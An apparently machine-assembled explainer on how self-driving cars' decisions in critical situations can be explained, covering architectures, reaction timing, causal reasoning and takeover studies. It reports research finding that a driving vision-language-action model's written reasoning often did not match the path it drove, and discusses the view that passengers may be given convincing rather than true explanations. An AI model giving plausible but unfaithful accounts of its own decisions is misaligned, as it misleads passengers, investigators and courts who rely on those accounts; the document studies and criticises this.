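# Explaining the decisions of self-driving cars in critical situations: methods, limits and rules

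## How a self-driving system decides, and how little time a critical situation leaves

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake without a person at the controls. Explaining one of its decisions means telling people why it braked, swerved or carried on at a particular moment. Passengers may want an explanation after a fright, investigators and courts after a collision, and engineers whenever they have a fault to fix. Explaining these decisions is difficult mainly because the cars now rely on deep neural networks for much of what they do. Such a network turns input into output through millions of numerical settings that a computer has adjusted against examples, rather than following rules that a person wrote. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, attribute the opacity of these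 networks to their size and high level of abstraction.

The hardest cases are critical situations, in which the vehicle must act within a few seconds to avoid a collision. For example, a pedestrian might step out from between parked cars 20 m ahead of a car travelling down a city street at 50 km/h. The car's design determines what happens inside it between the pedestrian's step and the start of braking.

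### Driver assistance and automated driving

Who was supposed to be driving also matters. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human driver. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, and the glossary in the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) reserves the term ADS for levels 3 and up. At level 3, as Kuznietsov and colleagues describe it, the person may do something else but must be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 nobody needs to be ready.

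A buyer can learn little about a car's software from its automation level. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies a trained driving network and a conventional safety system that runs alongside it for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where they are sold as level 2 assistance. The same combination is planned for a level 4 version of the S-Class, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. The British company Wayve plans to run robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and to sell hands-off assistance in consumer cars from 2027, according to a funding announcement by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, disputes that driver assistance grows into full autonomy and calls such an upgrade "a false summit".

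### One decision in a modular system

A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and people can read the outputs that pass between them. The example below shows how such a system handles the pedestrian, using invented but typical values.

1. **Sensors.** Cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures speed. A person can replay all of it.
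2. **Detected objects.** Perception software turns the signals into a list. A new line appears: pedestrian, 20 m ahead, 2 m to the right, walking left at 1.5 m/s, confidence 0.9.
3. **Predicted motion.** The software extends each object's movement a few seconds ahead, often as alternatives with probabilities: she walks on into the lane (0.8), or she stops (0.2).
4. **Candidate paths.** The planner draws up several options, such as full braking in lane, a swerve to the left, or mild slowing.
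5. **Chosen path.** It scores the options for collision risk, legality and comfort, and takes the best. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes such a design for self-driving trucks, under the name Proposer-Ranker.
6. **Control.** The last part converts the path into brake pressure and steering angle.

An engineer can print each of these results, which makes the design comparatively easy to debug. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives the example of an Aurora truck that fails to move off at a green light. Engineers can check stored values to see whether the system failed to detect the light, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver, or made the wrong decision from correct information. They can also test a repair to one part without testing it against every possible arrangement of traffic.

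Only the information passed between the modules is readable. If the perception module is itself a deep network, the object list may show "plastic bag" where there was a pedestrian, and nobody can read the reason from the network. Bagnell concedes this limit in a footnote, noting that a person can report having thought the light was red without offering any real insight into why. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also point out that errors in an early module pass into later ones and accumulate, so a planner with sound logic can still drive the car into someone because the object list is wrong.

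### The same decision in an end-to-end system

In an end-to-end system, one trained network, or a jointly trained chain, maps sensor data to a planned path or command. In the simplest version, the input is camera images and the output is a path. When the pedestrian steps out, some of the pixels change, the network processes them through many layers of arithmetic, and the new path slows to a stop. Some of the values computed along the way may well encode the pedestrian, but engineers didn't assign them that meaning or label them. A person who has only the video and the path cannot tell whether the car braked for the pedestrian, for the brake lights of the car in front, or for a shadow.

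Companies accept this because the joined-up network often drives better. Training adjusts all its internal values to suit the final task, while a hand-designed object list leaves out anything its designers did not think to include. Tesla took this route. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had liked the modular approach because it was easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

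However, "end-to-end" has more than one meaning. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, whom Understanding AI also quotes, uses it for a training method in which the error in the final path is used to adjust the whole network, which can still have distinct parts. Such a network can also produce readable outputs besides the path. EMMA, a Waymo research model from 2024, output detected objects and road elements from the same camera data as its planned path. These outputs help explain the path only to a limited extent, because they can list a pedestrian correctly while the path depends on something else. A few research groups base the decision itself on named concepts, and one such planner has run on a real car.

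### A vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model is a driving network that takes in images and text and outputs a planned path, often with text about it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a well-documented example. It takes in recent images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and any route instructions. Software converts these into tokens, the small units that language models process. A language model then writes a reasoning trace, a sentence or two about the scene and what the car should do. A separate decoder, conditioned on that trace, produces a path of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. The system represents the path internally as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which keeps it within what a car can physically do.

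So a person gets the images, the text and the path. Determining whether the text describes what actually produced the path is a separate and large problem.

Writing out the reasoning also takes time. On a workstation-class graphics card, one decision takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which are spent writing 40 tokens of reasoning. The version that writes no reasoning takes 29 milliseconds. The paper treats 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, so the version with reasoning meets it by 1 millisecond. A variant that also wrote out its path token by token took 312 milliseconds.

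### What the companies run

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, comes closest to the textbook modular system. Zoox (2026) lists localization, perception, prediction, planning and control as integrated functions. Aurora's trucks use learned components that pass human-readable predictions to each other. Tesla and Wayve describe their systems as single end-to-end networks.

Waymo's design is in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road, and a decoder that uses both to predict other road users' behavior and generate the car's path. Engineers train the whole system end to end, but it still outputs objects and road elements that software can check. It also passes along embeddings, which are lists of numbers with learned meanings,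 so the object list shows only part of what the decoder uses. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big for the car, then trains the compact "student" models that run on board to match them. An explanation drawn from a teacher would therefore, strictly, describe a different network from the one that drove the car.

All of these descriptions come from companies with a product to defend. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate. Wayve and Tesla argue that simple, large networks will eventually win. Understanding AI suggests that both camps exaggerate their differences, and notes that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly unified network includes a "safety expert sub-system". That seems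 right. For anyone who needs an explanation, it is useful to ask the manufacturer which intermediate results the car computes and whether its path depends on them, because the name of the architecture doesn't reveal either.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Whatever the layout, engineers have to train the driving policy, the function that turns what the car has sensed into its next planned path or control command. The simplest way is imitation learning. Engineers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until its path in each recorded scene is as close as possible to the one the human took. This works well for ordinary traffic but badly for rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping out 20 m ahead, because the recordings contain few of them. Torc's *Beyond Imitation Learning* argues that, for highway trucks, the situations that matter most are the least likely to appear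 in the logs, and that models that copy the logs eventually stop improving. The recordings also seldom show why drivers acted as they did, so imitation learning provides little basis for explaining the car's decisions.

Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The policy drives, nearly always in simulation, and receives a reward r for each action a that it takes in a situation s. Training pushes it towards actions that raise the total of future rewards, which Atakishiyev and colleagues write as

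R_t = Σ γ^(i−t) · r(s_i, a_i), summed from the present step i = t to the end of the drive.

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In simulation, a car can repeat the encounter with the pedestrian stepping out a million times, and even hit her, without hurting anyone. Waymo trains its driver partly this way. Torc reports that a camera-based policy trained without human driving paths kept improving where imitation had levelled off. In *Alpamayo-R1*, adding a reward for safe paths to rewards for good and consistent reasoning cut the rate of close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%. Engineers can read the reward function to see what they asked for in general, but not to find out why the policy braked late on a particular occasion.

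### The backup that can overrule the planner

Several companies use a second piece of software to check each path that a learned planner proposes, and this software can replace the path. In its simplest form, the check makes the car brake if it can stop short of an object only by braking immediately.

NVIDIA describes its safety layer as "deterministic, rule-based functions" designed to behave within defined bounds. A diagram in its product brief shows two routes to the controls, one for a validated path from the end-to-end model and one for a fallback path from a modular stack. Zoox runs a collision check with its own perception, so it can still trigger a stop for an object the main system missed. Few of these backups rely only on rules. Zoox's job notice *Software Engineer* (2026) says its checker mixes "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". Waymo's checker also uses AI,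 although it tests paths against hard physical limits and traffic law.

When one of the backup system's rules triggers, the rule, the measured distance and the threshold give about as good an explanation as possible. But if the backup took over, an analysis of the learned planner explains a path that the car never drove. Anyone asking why the car braked therefore first has to know whether the planner or the backup was controlling the car.

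### Half a second

Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. It equals the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. The car in the example is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The pedestrian is crossing its path and adds nothing to the closing speed, so the time to collision is 20 m / 13.9 m/s = 1.44 s.

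Braking takes up much of that. A car that brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs v²/2a = 13.9² / 16 = 12.1 m to stop. That leaves 7.9 m before braking must begin, which the car covers in about 0.57 s. In practice the time is shorter, because the brakes don't reach full force at once and the system may not detect the pedestrian in the first image.

A policy that runs ten times a second completes five cycles in 0.57 s. If braking starts one cycle too late, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 17 km/h; two cycles too late, at about 24 km/h. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. Faster cycles help somewhat. The truck developer Plus makes decisions 20 times a second, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which would give eleven complete cycles in the same time. At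 this speed, the car travels a metre for every 70 milliseconds the system spends writing out its reasoning.

A person would not have time to read the car's reasoning and act on it. If the car displayed its reasoning as soon as the first cycle ended, a tenth of a second after the pedestrian appeared, under half a second would remain. That is enough to read about two words at an ordinary pace of about four words a second. The 40 tokens that *Alpamayo-R1* writes come to roughly 30 words, which take seven or eight seconds to read. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 m. The person must then judge whether the explanation is sound and move a foot to the brake. Atakishiyev and colleagues put the usual length of a takeover, from the car's request to the human's manoeuvre, at a few seconds, even with no explanation to read.

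A second computer program could check the reasoning in time, and *Alpamayo-R1* lists such runtime cross-checks among the possible benefits of written reasoning. That program would be another backup, and people would later want its interventions explained too. People can use an explanation of a critical decision only before or after the event. An explanation given beforehand can describe to an approval authority or a passenger how the car treats people who step into the road. One given afterwards has to rely on whatever data the car stored to account for five or six separate decisions made in about half a second.

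## What an explanation of a driving decision has to tell, and to whom

Suppose the car in the example brakes in time. The pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, full braking begins 0.3 seconds later, and the car stops just under 4 m short of her. The passenger, whose coffee is now on the floor, asks why it did that. People use the word "explanation" for at least four different answers:

- A record of what happened: the system detected a pedestrian 20 m ahead, and 0.3 seconds later it commanded full braking.
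- A cause inside the system: the detection raised the collision score of every path that continued down the lane, so the planner chose a path that stopped.
- A justification: a person was in the lane, and braking carried less risk than anything else the car could have done.
- A design history: engineers trained the system with a heavy penalty for close encounters, so it learned to brake early and hard.

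### True answers that leave something out

Even a perfect record can leave the cause of a decision unknown. The end-to-end car, for example, might have braked for the pedestrian, for brake lights or for a shadow.

A driving decision can be justified without access to the car's software. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. A lawyer could use dashcam video to argue that a car was right to brake because a pedestrian stepped out. That justification would hold even if the network had braked for a shadow at the same moment. An engineer who traced the braking to the shadow would know its cause, but that cause would not justify the decision.

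According to Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, the design history is the answer that research most often neglects. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the part of the image that mattered helps a little, but the people in charge also want to know what in the training led to the mistake, because that may suggest where the system will make it again. In the pedestrian example, an engineer might find that the car braked late because it waited for its confidence in the detection to reach 0.8, but the company may have no record of why somebody chose that threshold. Even a full design history may not show why the car braked late on one particular evening.

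These differences are easy to miss in everyday language. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares two sentences about a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians were not crossing the road, the car would not have stopped" gives a cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" gives a reason for stopping, and it is true however the software arrived at its decision. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them round. Both questions make sense for a braking car, because braking is a physical process that people designed for a purpose.

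### Who asks, and how long they can wait

*2.8 Explainability*, guidance on automated vehicles by Omeiza and Kunze, lists passengers, pedestrians, developers, technicians, regulators, accident investigators and insurers among the people who may need explanations. Courts belong on the list too, as do remote operators, who help a fleet's cars from a control room. The table covers the six groups with the most distinct needs. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates based on what each person has to do with the explanation.

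| Who asks | Their question about the pedestrian | What they mainly need | How long they can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant | Why did we stop so hard? | Justification | Seconds |
| Remote operator | What did the car stop for, and is the way clear now? | Record, with live sensor data | Seconds to a minute or two |
| Engineer | What made the car brake when it did, and where else will that happen? | Cause and design history | Hours to weeks |
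| Crash investigator | What did the system detect, when, and how did it respond? | Record, then cause | Weeks to months |
| Court | Would she have escaped injury if the company had acted differently, and should it have? | Cause and justification | Months to years |
| Approval authority | How will cars of this type treat people who step out? | Design history, and justification of the general behaviour | Months, before the cars go on sale |

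A court can wait years for an explanation, provided that the car stored the relevant data at the time. Occupants and remote operators can't wait, so their explanations have to be short. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), which discusses robots in nuclear plants, suggests giving less detail in an emergency so that the explanation doesn't take up time people need to avert the danger. For a remote operator, that might mean one line of text and a camera image.

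An approval authority mostly asks about things that haven't happened yet. Luckcuck and colleagues describe an inspector who asks a robot why it can't drive to a certain point. The software tries out the instruction without moving the robot and reports that the point is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. An inspector could test a modular car similarly, by giving its planner a path across the pavement and seeing which rule excludes it. An end-to-end network may contain no such rule, so the inspector would have to run many simulated scenes and judge from the results.

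### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision inside the system. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found many explanations that were plausible but not faithful. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of the NVIDIA model that writes a sentence of reasoning before it outputs a path. The sentence typically reads like something a sensible driver would say, for example that the car will nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. In 155 scenes the sentence said the car would move left or right, but the path ended on the stated side in only 71, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The test may undercount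 matches when movements are small, since a car that edges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it began. But another driving model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, so the test can detect agreement where it exists.

Sheh and Monteath describe the opposite case, a printout of all of a network's weights (its learned settings) and activations (the values it computed for one decision). The printout would be completely faithful, but nobody could understand it. A short sentence can also be faithful and fail to convince. If the car braked for a shadow, a passenger who has just watched a woman step into the road is unlikely to believe that it did.

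Sheh and Monteath argue that passengers do not always need a faithful explanation. For ordinary users, an explanation they will accept can be better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour they are likely to see. Sheh and Monteath require the real decision process only for investigations and legal compliance. Miller likewise allows that persuading someone may sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause when the aim is to win trust.

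This position is risky for cars because, as Sheh and Monteath themselves point out, a user may be unable to tell the two kinds of explanation apart. A passenger who believes the car brakes for people, when it is actually reacting to other cars' brake lights, will trust it on a street with no other cars, where that trust is most dangerous. The explanation on the passenger's screen may also be used in court a year later.

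### Three levels of causal question

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires establishing what caused the decision. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels according to the information needed to answer them: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

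| Level | Pearl's notation | A driving question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x): the probability of y when we observe x | In the fleet's logs, how often do cars brake hard when a pedestrian is in the lane? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)): the probability of y when we make x happen | If a test team pushes a dummy into the lane, how often does the car brake hard? |
| Counterfactual | P(y_x \| x′, y′): the probability that y would have happened under x, when in fact x′ and y′ happened | This car ran the old software and braked too late. Would it have braked in time with the new software? |

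An answer at one level doesn't necessarily settle a question at a higher one. For example, one driving network might brake for people and another for the brake lights of the car ahead. In city traffic, pedestrians and brake lights usually appear together because the driver in front brakes for the pedestrian too. Both networks might therefore brake in 98% of logged scenes with a pedestrian in the lane. But if a test team pushes a dummy in front of each car on an empty track, the first car brakes and the second runs the dummy over. If brake lights were present in all the logged scenes, the team couldn't have learned this from the logs, however many it had.

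A car's written reasons raise the same problem. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs the network produces both the text and the path from shared visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. The words "pedestrian ahead" could then accompany braking in many logs without affecting it. To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers have to intervene, as Manalu and colleagues did when they rewrote the text and checked whether the path changed.

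The step from intervention to counterfactual is harder to see, so an example with invented numbers may help. A test team pushes the dummy out 100 times in front of a car with the old software, and the car brakes too late in 50 runs. With the new software, it brakes too late in 30. The runs differ in light, timing and sensor noise. Now a car with the old software brakes too late on a real street, in conditions like those of the tests, and injures someone. What is the chance that the new software would have braked in time?

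The tests are compatible with any answer from 40% to 100%. If the new software fails only in conditions where the old software also fails, it would cope with 20 of the 50 sets of conditions in which the old software fails, and the answer is 40%. If it fails only where the old software succeeds, it would cope with all 50, and the answer is 100%. More test runs of the same kind would make the figures of 50 and 30 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

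This range might matter a great deal in court. As Pearl describes the "but for" test in civil cases, a defendant is responsible if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action. If the claim is that the company should have installed the update, a probability of 40% fails the test and 100% passes it. Such examples illustrate the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) attributes to Bareinboim and colleagues. Under this theorem, two causal models can agree on everything at a lower level and still disagree at a higher one.

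Pearl observes that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have done without the drug. An engineer can, however, run the new software on the sensor data recorded in the crash. The replay is valid only until the moment when the new software would have braked and the old software didn't. After that, the car would have been in a different place and its cameras would have recorded different images, so the engineer has to simulate the rest.

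Even a correct counterfactual can mislead people about the cause. Miller describes chains in which one event pre-empts another that would have had the same effect. Suppose the planner brakes for the pedestrian, but the backup system would have braked a tenth of a second later if the planner hadn't. It is true that the car would have braked without the planner's decision, but this could lead people to conclude wrongly that the decision didn't cause the braking.

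### Why brake rather than swerve?

According to Miller's summary, most research on how people explain things finds that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation addresses the difference between them.

People often leave the foil unspoken. The passenger who asks "why did you brake?" could mean several things, and each needs its own answer:

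- Why brake rather than carry on? Because a pedestrian stepped out.
- Why brake so hard rather than gently? Because gentle braking, at 3 m/s², takes 32 m from this speed, and she was 20 m away.
- Why brake rather than swerve? Because there was a cyclist in the next lane.
- Why brake at that moment rather than half a second earlier? Because half a second earlier a parked van was still hiding her.

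"Because a pedestrian stepped out" is a poor answer to the question of why the car didn't swerve, since it would explain a swerve equally well. Miller makes the same point with the example of a woman who opens a door because she is hot. The heat explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

Contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than a plain "why" question, because the answer only has to cover what differs between the two cases. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller follows here, argues that people can answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes of the event. The passenger who asks about swerving doesn't need to hear how the cameras work or why the car was on that street.

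With a modular planner, an engineer can find out why the car braked instead of swerving by comparing the scores the planner gave to the two options and checking how the cyclist affected them. An end-to-end network may never have evaluated swerving as an option. In that case, it may still be true that braking was better because of the cyclist, but that justifies the choice without explaining what caused it.

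Researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, such as braking and swerving. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. For example, the car would have swerved if the cyclist had not been there. The two can support each other, but a tool that finds small changes to the input won't necessarily find one that leads to the outcome the passenger had in mind, such as swerving.

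### How engineers define explainability

Requirements engineers, who work out and write down what a system must do, have tried to turn all this into definitions that a company could build to. Much of this work starts from a template that Köhl and colleagues proposed in 2019, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) quotes. The template requires a system to be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of the thing to be explained. In the example, it might require the driving system to be explainable to crash investigators, after a collision, with respect to the timing of its braking. Critics replied that the template leaves open what people are supposed to explain. They have a point, because a log, a traced cause and a justification could each pass as an explanation of the timing.

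*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions, which disagree about what counts as an explanation. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make any representative member of the target group understand the matter, while Chazette requires only that it contribute to understanding. A log entry that gives an investigator one useful clue would therefore meet Chazette's definition but not that of Köhl and colleagues. The definition by Schwammberger and colleagues adds a goal, such as trust. The goal matters because an explanation that reassures passengers may not help an engineer find a fault.

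The sharpest disagreement is over whether an explanation must be correct. As Leue and colleagues summarize them, none of the four definitions explicitly requires this, so they propose defining an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably helps someone understand. Sheh and Monteath, by contrast, treat an after-the-fact rationalization as a legitimate kind of explanation that suits some uses and not others.

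Leue and colleagues are right to require that explanations be correct, at least for investigators and courts, but requiring proof is very demanding. They support their proposal with two invented scenarios about a traffic control system, and they concede that models of a system's surroundings can't be completely correct. Nobody has a provably correct, readable model of a large driving network either. Under a strict reading of their definition, an end-to-end car couldn't give any explanations.

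In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) say that a requirement for an explanation must specify who needs it, in which context, in what form, in how much detail, and how anyone will check that the system has delivered it. Their research concerns software in general, but vehicle engineers have struggled with the last of these.

Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck write explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and their interpretations varied with their jobs. They were also unsure how to make the requirements measurable. When checking the finished requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanations would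 help anyone understand the system. The results are preliminary and come from a single company, though the participants knew the feature well and had several established methods to work with.

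## Explanations for people in the car

An explanation given before a manoeuvre or a handover of control can prepare people in a self-driving car for what is about to happen. One given afterwards can correct their idea of what the car notices and how it reacts. Researchers have tested both kinds with volunteers, mostly in driving simulators and sometimes on real roads.

### A spoken warning as the car brakes

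In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a simulator. The students drove themselves, but the car braked automatically if something like debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. Within about a second of the braking, one group of 16 heard a voice say "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

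Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, against 1.06 times for those who heard the full message, a large gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suspect that the bare announcement encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car. "Obstacle ahead" alone made no difference compared with silence. In the full message, the reason may only have undone the harm of the bare announcement, so the experiment offers little evidence that people drive better with a spoken reason than with no message. The messages had no significant effect on the other five driving measures, which included collisions.

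Drivers who heard a reason did rate the system somewhat higher, at 24.32 against 21.35 on the sum of four ten-point questions. Koo and colleagues also report that the full message made drivers feel worst, and *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that explanations can overload drivers. The experiment only weakly supports this. The questionnaire asked how anxious, annoyed and frustrated drivers felt, not how hard they had to think. The published scores also contradict the text. Higher scores are supposed to mean better moods, yet the drivers who supposedly felt worst scored 15.57, against 11.75 for those who supposedly felt best.

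Long messages can also last longer than the event they explain. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and the seven-word message takes nearly 3. In the pedestrian example, the car stops about 2 seconds after she steps out, so the full message would still be playing after the car had stopped.

### How long people need to take over

Before a handover, the person has to act as well as understand. Takeover time is the time from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five studies used a real car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds overall and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle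 Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) still give 2.72 seconds as the average from the literature, but they warn against designing for it because a substantial minority of drivers take much longer.

In the pedestrian example, full braking must begin within 0.57 seconds. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average times for drivers to take control, and the fastest was 0.69 seconds. The average in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 31 m before the driver touched a control, and the pedestrian is 20 m away.

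Takeover time can vary considerably with what the driver was doing beforehand and how the request arrives. The table gives average differences that Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
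| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Of all these factors, anticipation is the closest to what an advance explanation could provide. Drivers gained that half second when requests came on a schedule, or when they could expect one from the traffic or weather. A car can warn drivers in advance about roadworks or fog, but not about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

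Better displays might help a little. Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and links head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, to 14.8% shorter takeover times. That would cut a takeover time of 2.25 seconds to 1.92. They also found that quicker takeovers went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes, so a faster response isn't necessarily safer. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they found that takeover times were 36.7% longer for urgent requests. Because the two analyses disagree on the effect of urgency, designers should be cautious about adopting any single figure.

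People can also act before they understand. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarizes experiments on how much warning to give. Drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning and most safely with 7, but their awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30. Takeover requests tend to put the action first. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* tested participants, some of whom had been sleeping, in a simulator. They were shown a red steering wheel with the words "Please take over!", and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. This told them what to do and by when, but not why. Thirty seconds would have been ample time to add a reason, such as a closed lane ahead.

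Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that researchers recommend with measured takeover times. The takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning times left an average of 6 seconds to spare. A car at 50 km/h travels 120 m in those 8.65 seconds. Handovers with an explanation are therefore realistic for a motorway exit that the system can predict, but in a sudden emergency the car has to react without the driver's help.

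### Takeovers on real roads

Takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. That is still twice the time available in the pedestrian example.

Drivers who supervise an assistance system often take over without waiting for a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They studied 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out cases where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged.

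The danger often increased after the handover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. A message at the handover would thus compete with braking for the driver's attention while the braking is still taking effect.

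Wang and Zhou also found that disengagement was more likely when the car closed in on the vehicle ahead more sharply than their model of human braking predicted. Perhaps these drivers wondered why the car hadn't braked yet, when they would have. The recordings came from cars running openpilot, an add-on system that can drive the car or only record it, and its users contributed many of them. These users probably know more about driving automation than most people.

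Some cars leave no time for any message. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before.

### Showing passengers what the car has detected

A display that runs throughout the journey avoids part of the timing problem. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers on real roads and used mixed reality to overlay graphics on their view. The graphics showed what the car had perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. They appeared either constantly or only in risky traffic.

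Showing passengers what the car had perceived improved their awareness of the situation and their ratings of trust, safety and usability, without adding to their mental load. The graphics gave no reasons for the car's actions, but a passenger who sees a pedestrian highlighted just before a hard stop may not need further explanation.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed by information. In the pedestrian example, though, the risk jumps only when the pedestrian steps out, so graphics triggered by risk would appear at almost the same moment as the car brakes. A constant display would at least have shown the passenger earlier in the journey that the car detects people on the pavement.

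### After a hard stop

In *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the same research group studied when passengers want explanations. Passengers rode on real roads in a car they believed was driving itself, while a hidden person drove. The dataset covers 15.2 hours. Data on the car's movements and the passengers' bodies were the most useful for predicting when passengers would want an explanation. This suggests that people often want one because they have felt something unexpected. In an emergency stop, that would be after the brakes come on.

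People differ a great deal on which events call for an explanation. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people, mostly students, to watch 38 short driving videos online and imagine being passengers. After each video, the participants rated how necessary an explanation was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings for individual clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

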